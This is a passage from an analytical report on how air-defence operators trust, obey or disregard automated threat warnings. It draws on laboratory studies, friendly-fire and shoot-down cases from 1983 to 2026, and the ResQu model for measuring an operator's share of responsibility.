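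Operators' response to advice also depends on whether it favours attacking or holding fire. When the robot disagreed with them, Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so they were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire. They had read a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and they were not under attack themselves. An air-defence crew under attack has more incentive to fire, and may well be easier to persuade to fire than to hold fire.

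### Why people disregard correct warnings

Operators disregard warnings because of self-confidence as well as repeated false alarms. *Understanding Is Key* reviews research in which operators who trusted their own abilities more than the machine's went back to working by hand. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. This is sensible because skilled people should need less help, but it becomes disuse when the machine is better than they are. The best cues in Wiczorek's experiment had a sensitivity (d') of 3.03 on their own, but students who combined them with what they saw themselves reached only 2.05 in one block of trials and 2.39 in another. They would have scored higher by obeying the cue every time. Douer and Meyer found that people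 who were poor at a task and had an accurate machine to help them also relied on it too little.

An operator may also already believe something that conflicts with the warning. Suppose the commander said at the start of the shift that a friendly training flight would come in from the sea. When the track turns red, the operator already has an explanation for it, and she may hear a garbled radio reply as the training pilot's. Each new fact then seems to confirm her explanation because she is using that explanation to interpret it. She can think the software is excellent and still believe that this warning is one of its rare mistakes.

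Operators miss other warnings among the false alarms. At the low threshold, the port's software produces about 17 false alarms for every true one. The operator has to pick the real attack out of a list of symbols that look the same, and may never look at the right one.

Investigators need to distinguish at least three explanations for why an operator held fire after a warning. She may have made a radio call, matched the track to a scheduled flight and rejected the warning for that reason. She may have seen the red symbol and dismissed it within a second, as she had dismissed hundreds before. Or she may have been talking to her commander and never noticed it. A log that records only "warning displayed, no launch" would be identical in all three cases. Records of radio calls, camera movements and the pages she opened would help to tell them apart. A press of an "acknowledge" button is weaker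 evidence, because a tired operator can do it out of habit.

The remedy depends on why the operator disregarded the warning. A louder alarm might reach an operator who noticed nothing, but it would only annoy one who has learned to dismiss alarms, and one who checked the flight schedule needs a better schedule. Laboratory experiments provide little evidence about unnoticed warnings because the participant usually has only one screen and one cue to look at. They can also make it hard to tell why someone rejected advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians showed "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials, but acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The count probably also includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so 45% of the total would otherwise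 mean that people rejected nearly all of it.

### From students to crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect trained personnel to perform such an identification task differently. Their later work with Samotin is evidence against this, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. It does not show that military training was the cause, because the cadets were volunteers from a single course and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets had also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, though the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice performance.

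The cadets also lacked pressures that real crews can face, such as a shift to finish, a commander on another line or the memory of dead colleagues. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Experience alone may not prevent complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

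The percentages from the experiments by Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues are the results that apply least well to weapon crews. Half the trials in those experiments contained a real signal, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. At the port, 1 object in 200 is hostile on an ordinary day, and the crew may never learn what a distant track was. The direction of some effects probably does carry over: people check less when checking is hard, rely on advice more when they are unsure, and lose patience with a machine that often gives false alarms. Estimating how often a Patriot or Phalanx crew would accept a false warning requires trials with those crews on those consoles.

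### When the check takes longer than the time left

None of these experiments compared approval mode with veto mode. Dixon's students had to press a key to report a failure, so doing nothing meant disregarding the alarm, as in approval mode. In the aircraft experiments and Holbrook's, participants had to choose an answer whether they accepted the warning or disregarded it. These experiments therefore don't show how often a supervisor in veto mode would accept a wrong warning by doing nothing.

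Approval and veto modes require different kinds of attention. In approval mode, the operator has to notice each warning before the weapon can fire, but if she consents to dozens of correct ones in a row, pressing the button may become a reflex. In veto mode, she has to act only when the machine is wrong. This is rare with a good machine, and people are most prone to complacency when monitoring highly reliable systems, so a veto can be least dependable in the weapons that seem most reliable.

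Both modes fail when the operator has too little time. Suppose the port operator needs 5 seconds to notice a warning and 35 to make a radio call, wait for a reply and consult the flight schedules. The object is 60 seconds away, and the interceptor must launch 15 seconds before the object arrives, so she has 45 seconds and can finish with 5 to spare. If two tracks turn red together, noticing the warnings and checking them one after the other takes 75 seconds, and the deadline for the second passes before she finishes checking it.

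The table uses the predictive values already calculated for the port to show what happens to 100 such unfinished checks if the operator does not touch the controls.

| Situation | Approval mode: the weapon holds fire | Veto mode: the weapon fires |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (19% of warnings right) | 19 real threats go unanswered | 81 shots at harmless objects |
| Raid (92% of warnings right) | 92 real threats go unanswered | 8 shots at harmless objects |

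Neither default is safe in both situations. If a commander leaves the battery in veto mode after the raid has ended, most of the shots that nobody has time to check will be at harmless objects. The operator can override the default by consenting or vetoing before she finishes her check, but she is then guessing, though her guess may be good if she knows the base rate. An inquiry into why she did not verify the target should first establish whether she could have.

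### Remedies

Telling people how often the machine is wrong is easy and helps a little. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 students look for mines in sonar images with software that was right 83% of the time. The software gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine in one setting and on 24% in another, where it missed fewer mines. Students who knew the rate trusted the software more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed steady when the setting changed, but they did not get better at finding mines. After some practice, students were right 84% of the time without the software and 81% to 82% with it, so an aid about as accurate as its users did not improve their accuracy.

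Showing operators a graded confidence score instead of only a label might let them reserve their checks for doubtful cases. The aircraft experiments come closest to testing this, because they described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested advisers, and Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how they described the adviser. The cadets were responding to an assurance, which is reasonable if the assurance is true. A manufacturer's unjustified claim, or a badly calibrated score of 90%, could influence an operator just as easily.

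The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely when a reliable machine does not explain its behaviour. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The same review favours designs that make people verify the output independently. At the port, such a design would show the operator a live camera picture of the object rather than a paragraph on why the software classified it as a missile.

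Training people by showing them the machine's failures can fail badly. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a simulated fire in which participants followed an evacuation robot that had already performed faultily in front of them, some even after noticing that it was going the wrong way. Short courses may also be risky if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most. In their data, people with more knowledge did better, at least among those with low confidence in their own ability, whose accuracy when they switched rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is a correlation, and no experiment here isolates the effect of a training course.

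Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request, since such measures have reduced overtrust in software that plans healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because every participant committed to an answer, with unlimited time, before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A forced pause also takes time, and while a ten-second delay hardly matters when planning a meal, the port operator had only 5 seconds to spare.

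## What happened in real cases, and who was held responsible

Crews have faced the port operator's choice in real conflicts, and official investigators have reconstructed what some of them saw. In several of the best-known cases, the machine never reported a threat. Someone misread a correct figure, the screen showed an object only as "unknown", or the radar detected nothing. Each case has to start with what the machine reported, because a crew can't disregard a warning it never received.

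### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to an air base in Kuwait. On 2 April, two missiles hit an F/A-18 flown by Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

Both shootings began with a false threat warning. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. MIT Technology Review explains that the system shows operators its classifications as icons on a screen, so a misclassified jet could look much like a real missile.

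The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which had failed, and got no reply. Some of the crew's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their view of other air traffic. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired to defend themselves. The Register (2004) reported that the British government blamed a "system error" and described the US troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

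Perhaps nobody meant to fire on the F/A-18 at that moment. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the apparent missile was real. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If Scharre is right, the crew accepted the warning only by leaving the system in that mode, much as a crew in veto mode accepts a warning by not intervening.

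The Army had trained its operators to behave this way. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that would make sense under a heavy missile attack. Patriot control officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

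The batteries had trained for a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days in Iraq they engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If only 1 sortie in 10,000 had triggered a false missile warning, there would have been about four false warnings alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of the warnings would have been wrong. This assumed false-alarm rate is 200 times lower than the port's 2%.

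The crews' trust in the software also had benefits, since a crew that doubted every icon might have let a missile through. The crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Board attributed much of the fault to people other than the operators. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. The Board recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. It blamed no individual in its public summary, and there is no publicly known prosecution of a Patriot crew member.

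### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier, and its air defences expected retaliation.

The unit was using a Tor, a Russian-made launcher that carries its own radar. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north. This made every direction on the screen wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

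By this account, the radar correctly detected an aircraft, but the misalignment made it report the aircraft's course incorrectly. There is no public evidence that the software labelled the aircraft hostile, and the operator seems to have concluded that it was hostile himself. He accepted false machine data, which is different from accepting a false threat warning.

The operator knew his country might come under attack, but civil flights were still leaving the airport because Iran had not closed its airspace. He tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He had instructions not to fire without an order. According to the Iranian investigators' timeline, he fired roughly 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, had earlier said the operator had ten seconds. The operator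 launched a second missile about half a minute after the first.

The misalignment doesn't fully explain the mistake. It changed the airliner's apparent direction but not its height or speed, and a cruise missile heading for a target wouldn't normally climb steadily. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of a plan to destroy the airliner and thought the operator had probably acted on his own. It also criticised Iran for failing to support its account with evidence, and blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open.

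Iran denied the shooting for three days. In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people, whom it did not name. It sentenced the launcher's commander to at least ten years in prison and the other nine to between one and three years. Relatives of the victims rejected the trial, saying it had protected senior officials. This is the only one of these cases in which a court is publicly known to have imprisoned anyone.

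### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. Recordings show that the airliner climbed throughout its flight and that its transponder was sending a civilian code. The crew nevertheless told their captain, Will Rogers, that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. American Homefront Project (2025) quotes the naval analyst Steven Wills, who cites the case as evidence that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". That is misleading about the altitude, which the system recorded correctly, but the display did make it easy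 to misread. The large screens omitted altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive readings on a smaller one to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

An official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that the F-14 report probably arose because an operator picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and connected it with the airliner. The inquiry attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to sailors unconsciously distorting the data to fit what they expected. Some later analysts instead attribute these reports to a change of track numbers. The combat system had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to a different aircraft, which was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that other aircraft.

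The crew's other checks did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. A sailor checked a list of commercial flights but overlooked flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer said the aircraft might be commercial. The airliner did not answer the ship's repeated radio warnings. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire. The missiles hit the airliner at about 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing.

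Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's altitude and civilian code, which should have counted strongly against an attack, but the crew failed to use this data. The case therefore resembles a disregarded protective warning, although Aegis never warned the crew to hold fire. It also did not warn them that the airliner was hostile.

The inquiry recommended no discipline. The general commanding US forces in the region proposed a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but the Pentagon overruled him. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command. The United States eventually compensated the victims' families without admitting liability.

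### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite early-warning system automatically issued explicit but false warnings that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow.

Petrov later said he had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the satellite system was new. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but that was weak evidence at first, because they could not detect missiles until those came over the horizon. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and he had to advise his superiors within the first few minutes. He told them it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting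 off high clouds.

By this account, he used his judgement in disregarding the warning. He doubted that a real attack would be so small, which was in effect an argument from base rates. In some interviews, though, he said he was guessing and put the odds at about even.

Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, also described the false alarm publicly in the 1990s, so the evidence for the incident does not come from Petrov alone. But the main source for Petrov's thoughts, and for much of what he did in the bunker, is interviews he gave many years later. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is also uncertain, because he did not control any missiles and the Russian government later insisted that a launch would have required confirmation from other sources.

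He had correctly disregarded a false warning. By his own account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm.

### Tower 22, Jordan, 2024

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The official explanation changed twice.

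Officials first said that air defences had mistaken the drone that struck a US base in Jordan for a US drone returning to the base at the same time, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. Other officials soon told The Spokesman-Review that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The Army's investigation, made public in 2025, contradicted the second explanation and complicated the first. According to press coverage of the findings quoted in RedState's opinion article *Investigation of Drone Attack on US Base in Jordan Reveals Complacency* (2025), the screen "pinged" and showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the watch team and a powerful camera were following the friendly drone as it landed.

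The difference matters for responsibility because mistaking the track for a friendly drone, unlike never looking at it, would have been a judgement, and perhaps a reasonable one. The investigation found a failure to "interrogate or assess" the aircraft, which makes inattention the more likely explanation. However, the track was labelled "unknown" rather than "hostile", so strictly speaking the soldiers disregarded an automated detection, not a threat warning.

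According to Iran Times (2025), the base did receive a warning from people, in an intelligence report that arrived about 90 minutes before the strike, when there were signs that an attack might be imminent. The soldiers on watch also had reasons not to react to every ping. Operators often could not tell birds from drones, and a request for a better radar had been turned down.

Noticing the drone might not have been enough to stop it. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* says that the base's only counter-drone defences were electronic systems designed to disable a drone or disrupt its course. An alarm could still have sent sleeping soldiers to shelter if it had reached them in time. According to a soldier cited by The Intercept (2024), small outposts in the region relied on warnings by secure telephone, which troops sometimes passed on by knocking on doors.

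The investigation nevertheless found that the attack was most likely preventable. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), the failures identified by the investigation included complacency, indecision and outright negligence. The investigation also criticised the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk". Responsible Statecraft calls this contradictory, because the base may have been refused better radar and anti-drone weapons months earlier. Both criticisms can be fair. If officers refused the equipment, they helped to create the danger, but the base's leaders still had to decide what soldiers should do when an unknown object appeared. No court-martial is publicly known.

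### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

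The cruiser's systems had failed to recognise the jets as friendly and showed them as "unknown". The crew then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind that Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships. The published findings don't mention an automated "hostile" label, so the main machine error was the failure to identify the jets as friendly, and it was the crew who judged them to be a threat.

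The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports weeks of repeated faults in IFF and in Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The crew had also just changed shifts. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, although they should have recognized the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points". Because they did not know about the fault, they had no reason to discount a missing IFF reply.

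Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three similar cruisers, published an unofficial account, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on Station HYPO before the Navy released its report. He writes that ships under attack that night were to destroy anything they could not identify as friendly. Under such a rule, a broken IFF system can be enough to get a friendly pilot shot down. Eyer also says that one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the radar lost it. According to Eyer, another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. He adds that someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. If he is right, both people and machines had indicated that the jet was friendly, but this information never reached the captain.

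The captain had minutes at most between the return of full radar coverage and the first launch. Officers on the carrier had a little longer to intervene. The battle watch captain, who could have stopped the shooting, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. During that time, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The official investigation put most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but acknowledged that he had low situational awareness and that his team failed to help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) says that investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet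 Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises a lack of joint training. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, also accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and inexperienced crews. The Navy later spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Officials said the IFF problem had affected more than just cruisers.

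It is unclear what happened to the people involved. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, which sounds like a dismissal. But the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a ceremony at which he handed over the ship after almost two years, which The Washington Times calls a standard tour. Eyer expected Hodges's career to be over but says the Navy did not fire him. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action across all the operators involved, but the Navy blacked out their names and any punishments.

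### Kuwait, March 2026

Two incidents in Kuwait early in the US war with Iran illustrate opposite errors. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Early the next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived.

Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) says that radar and other defences did not detect the drone that hit Port Shuaiba, and that no alarm sounded. The Army's report says that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and it neither blames anyone nor recommends discipline. It runs to nearly 400 heavily redacted pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Stephen Ramsbottom, a major who survived the attack, has asked Congress for an independent investigation. Because there was no alarm, the soldiers on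 watch cannot be blamed for ignoring one, but someone may still be responsible for where the soldiers were and what sensors protected them.

Much less is known about the F-15Es. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation (quoted in JNS, *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*). Kuwait acknowledged the incident. By September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

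Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which the "air defences" were a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot rather than a missile battery on the ground. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, he hit all three jets after they appeared on radar during a high alert and were declared hostile. The pilot accepted a false machine warning if software made that declaration, but followed a person's judgement if a controller made it. The official statements don't specify which it was or how long he had to decide. No punishment has been announced.

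### Comparing the cases

| Case | Automated threat warning? | Machine error | Human error | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes, false | Classified jets as missiles; IFF worked badly | Trusted the classification; left known IFF faults unfixed | No prosecution known |
| Flight 752, 2020 | None known | False directions, caused by the crew's misalignment | Did not realign the launcher; fired without an order; left airspace open | Ten people convicted |
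| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No | Altitude correct but hard to read | Reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | None; proposed censure overruled |
| Petrov, 1983 | Yes, false | Took sunlight on clouds for missile launches | None in the decision | Reprimand over the log, by his account |
| Tower 22, 2024 | No, only an unknown object | Radar often confused birds with drones | Did not assess the object; refused a better radar | No court-martial known |
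| Gettysburg, 2024 | None known | Did not show friendly jets as friendly | Took jets for missiles; did not pass on faults | Action taken, details secret |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | No | Missed the drone | None identified by the Army | None recommended |
| F-15Es in Kuwait, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Mistook allied jets for enemies | None announced |

The clearest automated threat warnings, in the Patriot and Petrov cases, were false. None of the cases in this section is a clear example of a crew dismissing a true automated threat warning. Tower 22 comes closest, but its screen showed only an unknown object.

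In these cases, punishment did not increase with the number of deaths. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over the 290 people killed on Iran Air 655, while Iran imprisoned ten people over the 176 killed on flight 752. The Gettysburg's captain received severe public criticism for an incident in which nobody died. Iran's trial followed three days of denial and intense foreign pressure, and outsiders could not test the evidence, so the two airliner cases do not show that Iran holds its forces to a higher standard.

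The people who investigated these incidents usually worked for the government or armed service involved, and they already knew the outcome. A climbing altitude or a friendly radio call is easier to notice once everyone knows that the aircraft was harmless. Secrecy also makes their conclusions harder to check. According to Ammon News, the Army withheld over half of the Tower 22 report, which is more than 4,500 pages long. Most of the cases come from air defence, so they provide little evidence about how officers treat warnings during planned strikes, such as the one that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

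The cases also cannot show how often people accept false warnings. Patriot crews in Iraq would have caused the same two shootdowns by accepting two out of 1,000 false missile warnings as by accepting two out of four, but in the first case they would have been remarkably careful. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not give the number of false warnings, so nobody outside the military can tell which is closer to the truth.

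When someone correctly rejects a warning, the decision rarely leaves a public record because nothing happens afterwards. The Register quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Without that witness, the episode might never have become public. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. Armed forces could better measure how often crews correctly reject warnings by logging every rejection and later checking what the object was, including on days when nobody fires.

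## Measuring how much of a decision was the operator's

A log of every warning and response would also let an armed force calculate how much its crews contribute to the decision to fire. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a method for this and applied it to a simplified autonomous weapon. Their measure of causal responsibility is based on how well the machine's label predicts whether the operator will fire. If the label predicts her choice perfectly, she contributes nothing to the decision by this measure.

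### Entropy and the operator's share

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. The question of whether an operator will fire at the next track has an entropy of 0.47 bits if she fires at one track in ten, and 0 if she never fires, because then there is nothing to guess. The model defines her share of the decision as:

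Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the entropy of her choice, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once Y is known. If she fires at every track labelled hostile and at no others, the label determines her choice, so H(X|Y) is 0 and her share is 0. If her choices are statistically independent of the labels, her share is 1.

The numerator, calculated from a log, is the joint entropy of the choice and the label, H(X,Y), minus the entropy of the label, H(Y). The preprint of the model's 2019 laboratory test misprints the second term as H(X), which gives the uncertainty about the label that remains once the human's choice is known. The 2018 paper has the correct formula.

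Suppose that during a raid the port's software labels half of all tracks hostile. The operator usually follows the label but sometimes goes against it, equally often whether the label is hostile or not. Her share is 72% if she goes against the label for one track in five, 29% for one in 20, and 8% for one in 100. A 29% share therefore doesn't mean that she overruled the software 29% of the time.

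Douer and Meyer also predict the share without a log. They treat the operator and the machine as two detectors, each with its own sensitivity (d'), and assume that she combines her evidence with the label perfectly. Her share then depends mostly on the ratio between the two sensitivities. In their example, where one object in five is a real target, the operator's share is below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive. If she is three times as sensitive as the machine, the decision is almost entirely hers. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is between 40% and 80%, and it is higher when both are poor, because a poor machine's label gives her little reason to change her mind.

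Even with a superior machine, the operator can have a large share of the decision if she and the machine's designers disagree about which error is worse. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% when the two use similar thresholds of evidence for calling something a target, but between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. In the second case, she has good reason to discount the machine's label, since it reflects the designers' priorities rather than hers.

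The model gives the same share in approval mode and veto mode, because the operator receives the same information and makes the final decision in both. This holds only if she has time to use that information. When checking takes longer than the time left, a weapon in veto mode does whatever the label indicates, and her share falls to zero. A weapon in approval mode never fires in those conditions, so there is no uncertainty to divide and the formula becomes zero over zero. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, by Saad and Meyer, extends the approach to decisions in which conditions change over time.

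### Students who should have obeyed the machine

Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most of them from the engineering faculty. Each student played a factory inspector and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for passing a defective one. The heights overlapped more for half the students, giving them a d' of 1, and less for the other half, giving them a d' of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak machine and a strong one.

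| Student's own d' | Machine's d' | Share predicted by the model | Share students took | Best possible combined d' | Combined d' achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The prediction is least accurate for weak students with a strong machine. They should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, and their combined d' of 2.0 was worse than the machine's 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The group would still meet a rule that only required people to have a large share in each decision.

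In a follow-up, 30 students with a d' of 1 used two machines that both had a d' of 2.3. With the machine from the first experiment, their share of the decision was 43%, close to the earlier 46%. The other machine had a much lower alarm threshold, so it caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the good ones. Its red squares were right 51% of the time, compared with 82% for the first machine. For this machine, the model predicted that the students' share would be 73%, and it was 85%.

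The students' share of the decision was larger in that condition because so many of the red squares were wrong, not because the students were better at judging rectangles. The same would happen at the port if an engineer moved the threshold from middle to low. The operator would have to do more of the work of telling airliners from missiles, even if she had no extra time or evidence.

The students judged their own contribution fairly well. Across the six combinations of student and machine, their average ratings correlated strongly with their actual shares of the decisions (0.94). But the ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed.

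Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and the students learned at once whether they had been right. Air-defence crews rarely get that much time or such immediate feedback. Douer and Meyer expect that future autonomous weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at tasks such as distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, which would put real operators in the position of the weak students with the strong machine. Experiments with rectangles cannot support that forecast, but they do show what may happen if it comes true and nobody tells the operators how they compare with their machines.

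### Blamed for obeying a reliable alarm

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on 30 milk containers signal the control room when a container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty, and if the operator believes the report, the detergent ruins the milk.

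Each container produces almost five true alerts a day, so 99.975% of alerts are true. The operators help to fill the containers and estimated that they could correctly remember whether one was empty nine times out of ten. But even when an operator remembers the container as full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. In that case, flushing the container costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, while walking over to look costs about 748 shekels, because it nearly always delays production unnecessarily. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. An operator who does so has a causal share of zero, because his actions are completely predictable from the alerts.

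Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk that the shift supervisor had put in the container half an hour earlier. A control-room operator thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the chief financial officer, the quality manager and a production worker judged him similarly.

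In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert and went to look, but the alert was true and the check caused a 15-minute delay. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but three of them, including the supervisor and the financial officer, still held him responsible for the delay. An operator at this factory could apparently expect blame for a loss whether he obeyed the alarm or questioned it. Five answers are only an anecdote, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The answers suggest that people hold others more responsible than they would hold themselves, but the students in the laboratory rated another person's responsibility about the same as their own.

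Although the operator's calculated share was zero, the managers had some grounds to complain that he had not consulted the supervisor, who knew that the container was full. The calculation included only two options, flushing the container or walking over to look, and omitted a quick call. Calling on every alert would save only about 1 shekel each time. But a container normally lasts four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is far more likely to be false than an ordinary one. If the operator had any reason to think that someone had just filled it, he should have asked. His zero share is correct for a policy followed over thousands of alerts, whereas the managers were judging what he did on one morning.

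### A true warning disregarded

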